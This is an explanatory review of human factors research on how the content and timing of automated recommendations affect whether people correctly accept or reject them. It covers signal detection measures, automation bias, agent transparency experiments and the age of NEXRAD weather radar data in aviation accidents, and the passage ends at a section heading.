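# How the content and timing of automation alerts affect human decision accuracy

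## What an alert can say, and how the response is scored

An automation alert is a message that an automated system sends to get a person's attention or prompt a decision. Some alerts only warn, such as a car's beep when the gap ahead is closing. Others include a recommendation that the person can accept or reject. These appear in hospital software, on ships' bridges, in military control rooms and in the approval requests that AI agents send to their human supervisors. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, run experiments on what alerts should contain and when they should arrive to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

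Take a dispatcher who runs delivery vans with the help of a routing program. The program could propose the same change of route in any of these forms:

- a bare notification: "Send van 12 by the north road."
- the recommendation with a stated reason: "Send van 12 by the north road. Flood on the south road."
- the recommendation with the reason and its time of report: "Send van 12 by the north road. Flood on the south road, reported 3 hours ago."

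Each alert gives the same advice, which could be wrong because the water may have gone down since the report came in. The alerts differ in how much information they give the dispatcher. With only the bare notification, she can trust the program or look for its grounds herself. Once she knows about the flood, she can check it with a roadside camera or a call to the driver. Knowing that the report is three hours old gives her a possible reason to doubt the advice, but not a clear one, since a flash flood may well have drained by then but a river that has burst its banks probably won't have gone down.

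"Timing" can mean two things here. The time of report is the age of the information behind the recommendation. Alert timing is when the message reaches the person, relative either to the event (ten seconds before a collision, say, or two) or to the person's own judgement (before the doctor has read the scan, or after). The two vary independently, so an alert can arrive early enough and still rest on stale information. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used both in its simulated convoy experiments. Operators saw the time of report, so they could tell how old the information was, and their decision time was measured from the alert.

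### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Incorrect rejection |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Incorrect acceptance | Correct rejection |

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) match these outcomes to terms from signal detection theory, the psychological theory of telling two kinds of thing apart. A correct acceptance is a "hit", an incorrect rejection is a "miss" and an incorrect acceptance is a "false alarm". The last term can confuse readers, because a false alarm usually means a warning about a danger that does not exist, but here it means something the person does. The table uses plainer names to avoid this confusion.

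Their own version of the table has another row for operators who override a wrong recommendation but then make a different mistake. So the two-by-two table works only where rejecting bad advice is enough to get the right answer. That is the case if the correct alternative is to keep van 12 on the south road, but if the dispatcher has to come up with a third route, she can be right to reject the advice and still choose a bad route.

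The acceptance rate, the share of all recommendations that a person accepts, is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not measure accuracy by itself. Suppose the dispatcher receives 120 recommendations in a month, 80 right and 40 wrong. She accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, 84 in all. A colleague who receives the same recommendations also accepts 84, made up of 56 right ones and 28 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 70%, but she has made 20 mistakes and he has made 52, which is the number he would make on average by accepting 70% of the recommendations at random.

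### Sensitivity, criterion and overall error

Two rates fully describe the pattern. H is the rate at which a person accepts correct recommendations, and F is the rate at which they accept incorrect ones. For the dispatcher, H = 72/80 = .90 and F = 12/40 = .30. For her colleague, both are .70, so whether the advice was correct made no difference to how often he accepted it.

H alone has the same weakness as the acceptance rate, because anyone who accepts every recommendation gets H = 1, though also F = 1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how the theory measures a person's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to accept. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the person an impression of how sound it is, and that the person accepts if this impression passes a threshold.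 Right recommendations look sounder on average, but some wrong ones look sounder than some right ones. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F. H can rise while F falls only if the impressions of right and wrong recommendations overlap less.

The calculation needs a function called z, which turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (the normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1). The z of a rate is the point that has that share of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the middle, so z(.50) = 0. A rate of .84 sits about one standard deviation above the middle and a rate of .16 about one below, so their z values are roughly 1 and −1. With that in hand:

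- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]
- overall error = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F, where p is the system's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are correct

A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and larger values mean better discrimination. A c of 0 means the person leans neither way, a negative c means they lean towards accepting recommendations, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values. The overall error is the rate at which the person rejected right recommendations plus the rate at which they accepted wrong ones, each weighted by how often that kind of recommendation occurs.

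For the dispatcher, z(.90) = 1.282 and z(.30) = −0.524, so d′ = 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.81 and c = −½(1.282 − 0.524) = −0.38. She discriminates fairly well and leans a little towards acceptance. Reliability is 80/120, or two thirds, so her overall error is ⅔ × .10 + ⅓ × .30 = .167, which matches the 20 mistakes in 120. Her colleague has a d′ of 0, a c of −0.52 and an overall error of .433.

The right remedy depends on which of the two numbers has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, so measures to improve their ability to detect faults would fail. Similarly, if people accept too many bad recommendations because their threshold for accepting is low, better evidence on the screen may help little.

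d′ is independent of the person's leaning only if both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread. Researchers need graded confidence ratings to test this, because plain accept-or-reject data are not enough. Small experiments have another problem, because z has no finite value for a rate of 0 or 1. A participant who meets six wrong recommendations and accepts none, for example, has F = 0. Of the several corrections Stanislaw and Todorov describe, the most common replaces the zero with half a trial, 0.5/6 = .083, which gives a z of −1.38. Another adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials, which gives .071 and a z of −1.47, and applies the same correction to H. That participant's d′ therefore depends partly on which correction the researchers choose. When a study has few wrong recommendations per person, the raw counts are often safer to use.

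### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the idea to AI systems and stress that people can show this bias even when other information contradicts the system. It leads to errors of commission, in which the person follows bad advice. For example, the dispatcher sends the van north even though the camera shows that the south road is dry. It also leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the system raised no alert about it.

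The table of four outcomes includes only errors of commission. If the program sends no message about a flood, there is nothing to accept, reject or score. Chen and colleagues draw on a related distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is taking no precautions because no alert has come. Most experiments on the wording of recommendations measure compliance. They can show that a better message reduces incorrect acceptances, but not whether people still keep watch between messages.

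*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not overcome it. The bias overlaps with complacency, in which a person monitors a system less closely, because attention is central to both. If training helps so little, the design of the alert message matters more.

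Still, an incorrect acceptance does not prove automation bias, because the dispatcher may have checked the camera and mistaken a wet road for a flooded one. Researchers therefore often measure decision time as well, on the theory that a quick acceptance involved little thought. Decision time is weak evidence by itself, because a clear message could make a decision both faster and better.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

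The best-known scheme for deciding what to put in front of a supervisor in this line of research comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen and colleagues define transparency as a quality of the interface: how well it lets a person understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model borrows from the theory of situation awareness, which describes a person's grasp of a changing scene in three steps (perceiving its elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what comes next). The matching levels of transparency are:

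1. what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes;
2. why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account;
3. what it expects to happen: predicted consequences, the chance of success, and how uncertain those predictions are.

The levels of transparency need not build on one another, as the steps do in the theory of situation awareness. Chen and colleagues suggest that under time pressure an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, not the reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) restates the levels as independent and extends the model to include information from the person to the agent.

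The bare notification to the dispatcher is level 1, and mentioning the flood adds level 2. The time of the report is harder to classify. It is level 2 because it describes the grounds for the advice, but it also suggests uncertainty, which belongs to level 3. The dispatcher still has to work out how much uncertainty three hours implies.

Chen and colleagues expect transparency to help people trust a system as much as its reliability warrants, so an operator who sees how an unreliable agent works should trust it less. They hope operators will accept most correct recommendations and reject most incorrect ones. They also acknowledge that every added item gives the operator more to read and process.

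They hope that a stated reason will let people check the advice. The dispatcher reads "flood", looks at the camera, sees a dry road and rejects the recommendation. F falls, H holds steady or rises, and d′ goes up. The opposite prediction is equally plausible. A reason makes advice sound considered, so people may feel that it has already been checked. The dispatcher may then accept "flood on the south road" as a reason to go north even when there is no flood. In that case, H and F both rise, c becomes more negative, and d′ stays about the same.

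Many of the usual measures cannot distinguish checking from persuasion. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites a 2015 study by Zhou and Chen in which a display of how a machine-learning system worked improved people's ability to monitor the system and increased their acceptance of its results. Better monitoring favours the checking account, but persuasion could also increase acceptance, unless the increase was limited to results that deserved it. The paper also treats increased trust as a benefit of transparency in several experiments, but trust is ambiguous in the same way.

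Invented figures for the dispatcher, again with 80 right and 40 wrong recommendations, show how far apart the predictions are:

| | H | F | Acceptance rate | d′ | c | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notification | .90 | .30 | 70% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 16.7% |
| With a reason, which she checks | .90 | .10 | 63% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 10.0% |
| With a reason, which persuades her | .95 | .45 | 78% | 1.77 | −0.76 | 18.3% |

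Persuasion raises her overall error here, but only because a third of the advice is bad. If H and F stay the same but the program is right 90% of the time, her error is 12% with the bare notification, 10% if she checks the reason and 9% if the reason persuades her. With these values of H and F, persuasion leads to fewer errors than the bare notification whenever reliability is above 75%. Leaning towards acceptance is sensible when the adviser is reliable enough, so an experiment that finds fewer errors overall may show only that participants leaned towards acceptance. The overall figure also weights every mistake equally. If an incorrect rejection delays a van by ten minutes and an incorrect acceptance sends it into a river, the dispatcher's employer should care much more about F than about the total.

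## How to explain the effect of the time of report

Wright and colleagues tested all three kinds of message in two experiments. People supervised a simulated convoy and watched the vehicles' cameras for threats, while an agent recommended changes of route. In the first experiment, each person received 18 recommendations over three missions. Twelve were right, and six were wrong because the convoy's commander had sent newer information than the agent had. One group of 20 people saw bare notifications, another also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and its time of report.

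Telling operators how old the agent's information was seems to have made them worse at spotting stale advice, when it should have helped. People who saw only a reason accepted an average of 1.14 of the 6 wrong recommendations. People who also saw the time of report accepted 2.65, not far below the 3.25 accepted by those who got only a notification. Wright and colleagues attribute this to the time being ambiguous and to operators having too much information. The time may also have made the advice look more credible, or the groups may have differed by chance.

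### Chance and mixed use

With 20 people per group, the difference between 1.14 and 2.65 is statistically significant (p = .016), but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.7, so the real effect could be slight or very large. In the second experiment, where the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, people accepted an average of 0.90 wrong recommendations with the reason alone and 1.50 with the time added, a difference that was not significant. The randomly assigned groups were also slightly uneven. In the first experiment, 13 of the 20 people who saw the reason alone were in the upper half of the sample on a memory test, compared with 8 of the 20 who also saw the time. Memory scores had no significant effect on correct rejections in that experiment, so this imbalance probably explains little of the difference. Two results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance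 alone, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The people who saw the time also fell into two groups, which the average doesn't show. The published counts imply that six of them accepted every right recommendation and no wrong ones, for a perfect score of 18. The other 14 accepted an average of 3.8 of the 6 wrong recommendations. That is close to the average of 3.6 among the 18 people who accepted at least one wrong recommendation with a bare notification. With the reason alone, 11 people accepted at least one, and they averaged only 2.1.

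People who saw the time of report made up 6 of the 12 perfect scorers in the first experiment and 3 of the 4 in the second. If perfect scores were spread randomly across the three groups, there would be about a 4% chance of this group having nine or more of the 16. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in. Still, seeing the time may well have helped some people and hurt others, and a good explanation should allow for that.

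### Overload

Wright and colleagues write that the extra information began to overwhelm participants. But in the first experiment, the extra information was a single item, such as "TOR: 1 [hr]". The simulation also paused when participants acknowledged a recommendation and resumed only after they made a decision, so they didn't have to consider the message while watching for threats.

After their three missions, participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about six kinds of demand. The table shows the average ratings; higher ratings mean more demand.

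| | Bare notification | Reason | Reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: overall workload | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| Experiment 1: time pressure | 55.5 | 61.8 | 45.8 |
| Experiment 1: mental demand | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Experiment 1: effort | 76.3 | 71.3 | 72.3 |
| Experiment 1: frustration | 49.3 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| Experiment 2: overall workload | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| Experiment 2: time pressure | 54.3 | 51.3 | 46.0 |

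If the time had overloaded people, most of these ratings should have gone up from the second column to the third, but nearly all of them went down. The differences in overall workload in the first experiment are well within chance (p = .509), according to Wright (2016), *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, the dissertation that contains both experiments. The drops in time pressure and frustration are larger, but they miss the stricter threshold that the researchers set because they were testing six ratings at once. This evidence is too weak to show that the time made the job easier. Physical demand is the one clear exception to the downward pattern. It rose from 11.3 to 17.8, and it is hard to see how a number on a screen could have caused that.

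Effort ratings were highest with the bare notification, and adding the time to the reason raised them by one point. The researchers' own summaries don't fit these ratings well. In discussing the first experiment, they say that effort rose as the messages grew fuller, and Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* that the ambiguous information increased effort. Eye tracking, which gave complete data for only 12 people per group, doesn't show that adding the time increased effort either. Pupils tend to widen under mental load, but they were slightly narrower when the time was added (3.46 mm) than with the reason alone (3.56 mm), and the difference wasn't significant.

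Low workload ratings may not rule out overload, because overwhelmed people could give up and then feel less pressed. Wright and colleagues suggest something similar when they interpret the low time pressure as a possible sign that operators had dropped out of the loop. A single rating at the end of the session could also miss brief moments of strain. But if low ratings support the overload explanation as well as high ones do, the ratings can't test it, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

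The second experiment is a better test of overload because its messages were much longer. They listed each hazard on both routes with the weight that the agent gave it, and the fullest version added a separate time for each hazard. Overload should have been worse with these messages, but adding the times raised incorrect acceptances by 0.60, compared with 1.51 in the first experiment. The one sign of strain was that people who saw the times spotted an average of 40.3 threats on the vehicles' cameras, compared with 47.7 for people who saw only the reasons. In the first experiment, these averages were almost identical, at 44.8 and 45.1. Overload may therefore have mattered with the long messages, but it is a poor explanation of the first experiment, where the effect on decisions was clearest.

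### Added credibility

A precise time could make a recommendation look better founded than it is. Trust ratings in the first experiment partly fit this idea. On a scale from 12 to 84, they averaged 54.4 with the reason alone and 61.6 with the time. However, they averaged 58.6 with the bare notification, even though it gave no details, and in the second experiment all three averages were between 50.9 and 52.0. Participants also filled in the survey after the missions, so going along with the agent may have led them to trust it, rather than the reverse.

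Another check uses signal detection theory. Suppose the time had only made people more willing to accept recommendations, without changing how well they told right ones from wrong ones. Given how many wrong recommendations they accepted, they should have rejected only about 5 of the 240 right ones. They rejected 15, compared with 22 for people who saw the reason alone. This suggests that people also got worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, which added credibility doesn't explain. However, this is a rough calculation from group averages, and two or three unusually suspicious participants could account for the difference between 5 and 15.

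### Ambiguity

The experimenters told participants that the time of report showed when the agent had received its information, but not how to use it. Wright and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest that participants may have relied on personal experience and so used the time in different ways. This explanation fits the split between the perfect scorers and the rest better than overload or credibility does.

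Confusion alone doesn't explain why people accepted more recommendations, since it could just as easily have made them reject more. The reason may be that participants had been told the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, so those who didn't know what to make of "4 hours" could take the detour and feel they were playing safe. In the second experiment, participants could see hazards on the detour as well as on the original route, which made accepting a less obvious default, and the time of report had a smaller effect.

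Decision times don't help much to explain the effect. In the first experiment, people took 7.9 seconds over an incorrect acceptance when the message included the time and 6.1 seconds when it gave only the reason, which seems more like puzzling over the message than paying less attention. But the difference was not significant, and it was reversed in the second experiment, at 12.4 seconds with the time and 14.4 with only the reason.

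To see what operators were missing, suppose that a report was true when someone made it, and that the hazard has a half-life: half of all such hazards clear within that period, half of the remainder within the next, and so on. If t is the age of the report and h is the half-life, the probability that the hazard is still there is

P = 0.5^(t/h)

The agent's messages gave ages such as 1, 4 and 6 hours. Their meaning depends entirely on h.

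| Age of report | Half-life of 30 minutes | Half-life of 2 hours | Half-life of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 71% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 25% | 79% |
| 6 hours | 0.02% | 12.5% | 71% |

An operator can't turn the age of a report into a probability that the hazard is still there without knowing how long that type of hazard, such as dense fog or a roadside bomb, tends to last. For example, a six-hour-old report of a hazard with a 12-hour half-life deserves as much belief as a one-hour-old report of a hazard with a two-hour half-life.

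Knowing the right probability would not have been enough for the operator to decide. If the detour is at least as safe as the original road, a 12.5% chance of a bomb is a good reason to take it. An operator considering only the age of the report should nearly always have accepted the detour.

The operators had newer information that could justify overriding the agent. Messages from a commander told them whether a hazard was real or had cleared, and two updates per mission gave them grounds for an override. Each mission lasted about half an hour, so if the simulated clock ran at normal speed, anything the commander reported during the mission was more recent than information the agent had received an hour or more earlier. The rule that worked was to believe the commander when the commander and the agent disagreed.

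These invented figures show how much a newer report can change the chance of a hazard. Suppose the commander sends an all-clear for 90% of clear roads and, by mistake, for 10% of roads that are not clear. With a two-hour half-life, an all-clear cuts the chance of a hazard from 71% to 21% if the agent's report is one hour old, and from 25% to 4% if it is four hours old.

This would explain how the same message could help some people and mislead others. An operator who compared the two sources would see that the agent's information was out of date. Another might think "1 hour" sounded fairly recent and forget what the commander had told her five minutes before. Nobody has shown that participants reasoned this way, but this explanation fits the results best of those so far.

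### When the time stamp measures the wrong thing

A time of report can mislead even people who know how to use it if it refers to the wrong event. The convoy agent reported when it had received its information, but someone may have seen the fog or the bomb well before that. Weather displays in aircraft have a similar gap, which has had fatal results.

NEXRAD, the US network of weather radars, supplies images that pilots can view in the cockpit. Each image is a mosaic of scans, and the display shows the age of the mosaic, not of the weather data in it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US aviation accidents, warned in a safety alert that in extreme cases the oldest data in a mosaic can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates (NTSB, 2012). The agency had recently investigated two fatal accidents in which pilots had these images available near fast-changing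 weather.

In one of the two accidents, a pilot and four passengers died when their aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower. The last three images should each have displayed an age of one minute, but the pilots' association AOPA reports that the weather in them was six, seven and almost eight minutes old. The displayed minute was the time the weather service took to process the data, according to Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous*. The manual for the pilot's device warned that the data were not real-time and were suitable only for long-range planning.

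Suppose a gap between two storms has a half-life of ten minutes. A pilot who thinks the image is one minute old will put the chance that the gap is still open at 93%. If the image is really eight minutes old, the chance is 57%. Her reasoning is sound, but the wrong age makes her overconfident. In this case a precise time stamp can add false credibility, though we can't tell from the accident how the pilot involved interpreted the number, or whether he looked at it.

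Later guidance has mostly tried to teach pilots about the delay. Aviation Week notes that the Federal Aviation Administration covers it in both its pilot's handbook and its aeronautical manual, but some pilots with NEXRAD still fly into thunderstorms. The article identifies 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentions NEXRAD, eight of which involved loss of control in flight. These accidents can't show whether the time stamp does more harm than good without a count of the flights on which pilots used the same display safely.

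Another approach is to correct the time stamp. *Echo Age in the National Radar Mosaic* (Reeves, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) describes an experimental product, developed in response to the NTSB's alert, that shows how old each radar echo was when the system assembled the mosaic. This would tell pilots which parts of the picture are old, but they would still have to judge how quickly this kind of weather changes.

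### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be to repeat the first convoy experiment with the same message, but tell only half of the participants to go by the commander's message if it is newer than the agent's report. If ambiguity caused the errors, this rule should reduce incorrect acceptances to the level seen with the reason alone, or lower. If overload caused them, the rule should not help, because it gives participants one more thing to remember.

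The rule might also keep people from finding the report more credible than they should, so another group should see an equally short but irrelevant detail, such as a report number. If showing the report number also increases incorrect acceptances, the cause is extra detail in general, which either distracts people or impresses them. If only the time increases them, the cause is how people interpret the report's age.

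The experimenters should also vary the stated age independently of whether the recommendation is right, and record the age shown at each decision. People who take a low age as a sign of quality will accept more recommendations when the stated age is one hour than when it is six, whatever the commander has told them. Wright and colleagues' tables sort errors by type of message and not by the age shown, so readers can't use them to check for this effect.

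Group size also matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, researchers would need about 25 people per group if the effect were as large as in the first experiment, and nearly 80 if it were as small as in the second.

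## Assigning uninhabited vehicles: do fuller reasons improve acceptance and rejection?

In the first convoy experiment, people who saw a reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only a notification, but groups of 20 are too small to settle whether reasons generally help people check advice or merely persuade them. Other researchers have tested larger groups on choosing which uninhabited vehicle, such as a drone or a crewless boat, to send on a mission. A program recommends a vehicle, sometimes wrongly, and the person accepts or rejects the recommendation. These experiments vary how much of the program's reasoning the person can see, not when the program reports.

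### The task and its displays

Most of the evidence comes from a group at the University of Western Australia, which designed its displays with advice from Australian defence scientists. In the group's task, the participant sees a map with two vehicles and an area to search. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, ease of detection and fuel use, and lower scores are better. Percentages show how much each score matters on the mission, and they can make the choice between vehicles easy (80, 10 and 10) or hard (45, 45 and 10). Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic and show how much each one adds to or subtracts from a score. A symbol counts only if it lies on a vehicle's path.

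The program, called the Recommender, proposes one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. It errs by overlooking a symbol or miscalculating its effect. After each mission, participants learn whether they chose correctly and whether the Recommender did.

Suppose that time counts for 80% on an invented mission. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 28, but a thunderstorm on vehicle 1's path adds 14 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. The Recommender overlooks the storm and recommends vehicle 1. What the participant sees depends on the display:

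| Display | What it adds | What it shows on this mission |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the map, the weights and the recommendation | "Vehicle 1" |
| Low | Table rows sized by the weight of each score | A large row for time |
| Medium | Bars with the Recommender's final scores, in some versions with "better" and "poorer" labels | Bars of 20 and 28 minutes |
| High | The symbol of each factor that the Recommender counted, and the amount it added or subtracted | The same bars, with no storm symbol above the first |

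The map shows the storm with every display. With the high display, participants can compare the graph with the map and see that the storm symbol is missing from the graph. With the medium display, they have to redo the sum to find out that 20 should be 34. A mistake is not always a reason to reject the advice, because the researchers included missions on which the Recommender's error was too small to change the right choice.

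The group equates its low display with level 1 of the transparency model by Chen and colleagues, and its high display with all three levels. Much of the information added in the high display shows how each score was calculated, which belongs at least as much to the program's reasoning (level 2) as to its expectations (level 3).

### More agreement and better discrimination

In an early study of a similar task, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed team of robotic vehicles with an agent that offered a first and a second choice of plan. Each person completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. On three of the eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence, made the agent's advice wrong. Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency,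 while workload and response time did not.

Better performance could come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice or both. With only three wrong recommendations per level, each person's correct rejection rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. In their systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe a study in which correct acceptances and correct rejections both rose with transparency, and a similar study with more correct responses overall.

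The Australian experiments mostly find that fuller reasons improve only correct acceptances. The clearest figures come from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), in which the Recommender was right on 75% of missions. The experiment also tested statements of how confident the Recommender was. Among the 64 of 131 participants who saw no such statements, correct acceptances rose from 85% with the low-transparency display to 91% with the high-transparency one, while correct rejections barely changed, from 72% to 73%.

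If the fuller display had only made people readier to agree, they should also have accepted more of the bad advice. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much more, using the group averages:

| | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Low display | 85% | 72% |
| High display, if people had only become readier to agree | 91% | 61% |
| High display, if they had only discriminated better | 89% | 77% |
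| High display, as measured | 91% | 73% |

People therefore seem to have become both better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18) and more inclined to agree (c fell from −0.23 to −0.40). The stronger inclination to agree offset most of the increase in correct rejections that better discrimination should have brought.

Overall error fell from about 18% of missions to 13.5%, almost entirely because people rejected good advice less often. Correct decisions were also faster, taking 10.7 seconds instead of 11.9. The group usually reports times for correct decisions only, and most of those are acceptances of good advice, so these times can't show whether people were hasty when they accepted bad advice.

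Better discrimination is the less dependable of the two changes. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. In the first, with 73 people, correct acceptances rose from 88% with the low display to 92% with the high one, but discrimination (d′) did not change significantly. The bias towards agreement increased significantly, from −0.30 to −0.48. These averages imply correct rejection rates of roughly 72% and 67%, a difference within the range of chance. On these figures, the fuller display mostly made people more likely to agree with the Recommender.

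In that experiment, participants studied each mission for six seconds before any advice appeared. The low and high displays also alternated unpredictably, which may have kept people from developing a consistent way of reading the fuller one. The second experiment, with 88 people, removed the preview and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. Correct acceptances again rose with the fuller display, but correct rejections did not, and the overall effect on d′ narrowly missed significance (p = .07).

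Practice seems to have mattered. Among people who saw the displays in their first block, d′ was no better with the high display than with the low one, but among those who saw them in their last block, d′ was clearly better with the high display and correct decisions were faster. The participants were students still learning the task, so an average over the whole session may understate how much the high display can help a trained operator. But an operator who has received mostly good advice for months could stop reading the graph.

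When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments, fuller displays improved discrimination and increased agreement but did not improve correct rejections. They also cite a 2021 vehicle-assignment experiment by Bhaskara and others in which greater transparency led people to reject less of the bad advice and lowered their sensitivity.

### When the advice is often wrong

A display that exposes the Recommender's mistakes can help only if people look for them, and how hard people look may depend on how often they expect to find mistakes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 193 people, who each completed 120 missions. The study compared the medium and high displays when the Recommender was either 65% or 90% reliable. Participants did not know the exact figure,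 but the instructions called the Recommender either "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable".

The rates of correct rejection were:

| | 65% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Medium display | about 67% | 67% |
| High display | 76% | 65% |

The approximate figure in the first cell is inferred from the published tests. When mistakes were common, people with the high display rejected about nine percentage points more of the bad advice than people with the medium display. When mistakes were rare, that advantage disappeared. This fits the idea that people compare the graph with the map only if they have reason to suspect a mistake.

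This result is tentative. Correct rejections with the high display fell significantly as reliability rose, but the test of whether reliability affected the two displays differently gave p = .12. Each participant also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations at 90% reliability, so the estimates are noisy. Tatasciore and colleagues later wrote that the high display improved correct rejections at low reliability, a stronger claim than the original statistics support. Still, the pattern could help explain the early success of Mercado and colleagues, whose agent was wrong on three missions in eight, often enough to keep people suspicious.

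Gegoff and colleagues' main finding was that lower reliability cut correct acceptances of good advice from roughly 92% to 84% with the medium display, but hardly changed the rate with the high display. They conclude that the high display stopped people from rejecting sound advice from a program with a poor record. The high display also cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and slightly reduced workload.

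But an acceptance counted as correct only if participants chose the right vehicle and also correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Someone who accepted good advice but misjudged the information behind it scored the same as someone who rejected the advice. Misjudging it was easier with the medium display, which gave totals without showing how they were calculated. The same effect appeared on 90 missions that were identical at both reliabilities, so a different mix of missions can't explain it, but the unusually strict scoring could. The high display may have helped people understand the calculation without making them much more willing to use good advice.

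This experiment counted the Recommender as unreliable on every mission with inaccurate information, even if it recommended the right vehicle. Its recommendations were therefore correct more often than the reliability figures of 65% and 90% suggest, and an overall error rate calculated from those figures would be wrong.

### When checking costs money or effort

In most of these experiments, participants could check the advice only by looking more closely at the screen. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) let participants verify the advice with a calculator, but participants lost money when they used it. The researchers also varied how much money was at stake in each decision.

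When the stakes were high, people checked more often and rejected more of the bad advice. People with the more transparent display checked less often than those with the less transparent one, and their decisions were no more accurate. High stakes slowed decisions only for people with the less transparent display. The researchers count less checking and faster decisions as benefits.

An example with invented figures shows when that is right. Suppose the advice is correct 80% of the time, choosing the wrong vehicle costs $1, and a check costs 10 cents and always reveals the right answer. For someone who would otherwise accept the advice, a check saves an average of 0.20 × $1 = 20 cents, so it is worth paying for. If the display lets her reduce her chance of a mistake to 5%, a check saves only 5 cents and she should skip it. If the wrong vehicle then costs $3 instead, a check saves 15 cents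 and is worth paying for. The participants likewise checked less with the fuller display and more when the stakes were high.

Now suppose the display only makes her believe that the chance of a mistake is 5%, when it is still 20%. She skips the same checks and loses money. Checking drops in both cases, so we have to look at accuracy to tell them apart. People should have made more mistakes if the fuller display was useless and they checked less, and fewer if it was useful and they checked just as much. An unchanged error rate suggests that people used the display to save money and time. That is reasonable for participants who pay for their own checks, but a commander might prefer that they spend the money on checking.

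The effect of high stakes may depend on having a tool like the calculator. Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment used the same kind of financial incentive without such a tool, and the stakes made no significant difference to accuracy.

The same two experiments tested whether people would use the fuller display better if they asked for it themselves. The researchers reasoned that someone who requests information probably values it and will read it thoroughly. Participants could choose the fuller display without penalty or delay, but did so on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Of the 161 people across both experiments, 33 never chose it and 16 always did.

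In the first experiment, participants tended to choose the high display for missions they considered harder. They rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display, and the missions for which they wanted the high display averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes did not significantly affect the choice (40% against 37%).

Letting people choose the display did not make them more accurate than always giving them the high one. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the good advice when they could choose, compared with 92% with the high display and 88% with the low one. When they could choose, they used the high display on fewer than half of the missions, which suggests that they often requested it where it was most useful. But correct rejections did not improve, and workload was higher after the block with the choice. The experiments also cannot show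 whether people read the display more carefully when they had requested it, because they requested it on harder missions, where mistakes were more likely anyway.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct intervention, a message telling people to take their time and check the display carefully. Participants accepted or rejected advice about the same kind of missions, with low and high transparency, and one group received the message when their trust was inappropriate. Higher transparency improved accuracy and decision time, but the message did not improve accuracy with either display. This fits the earlier evidence that instructions do little against automation bias. Telling people to check is probably not enough if they don't know which of the many figures on the screen to check.

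### How much the person already sees

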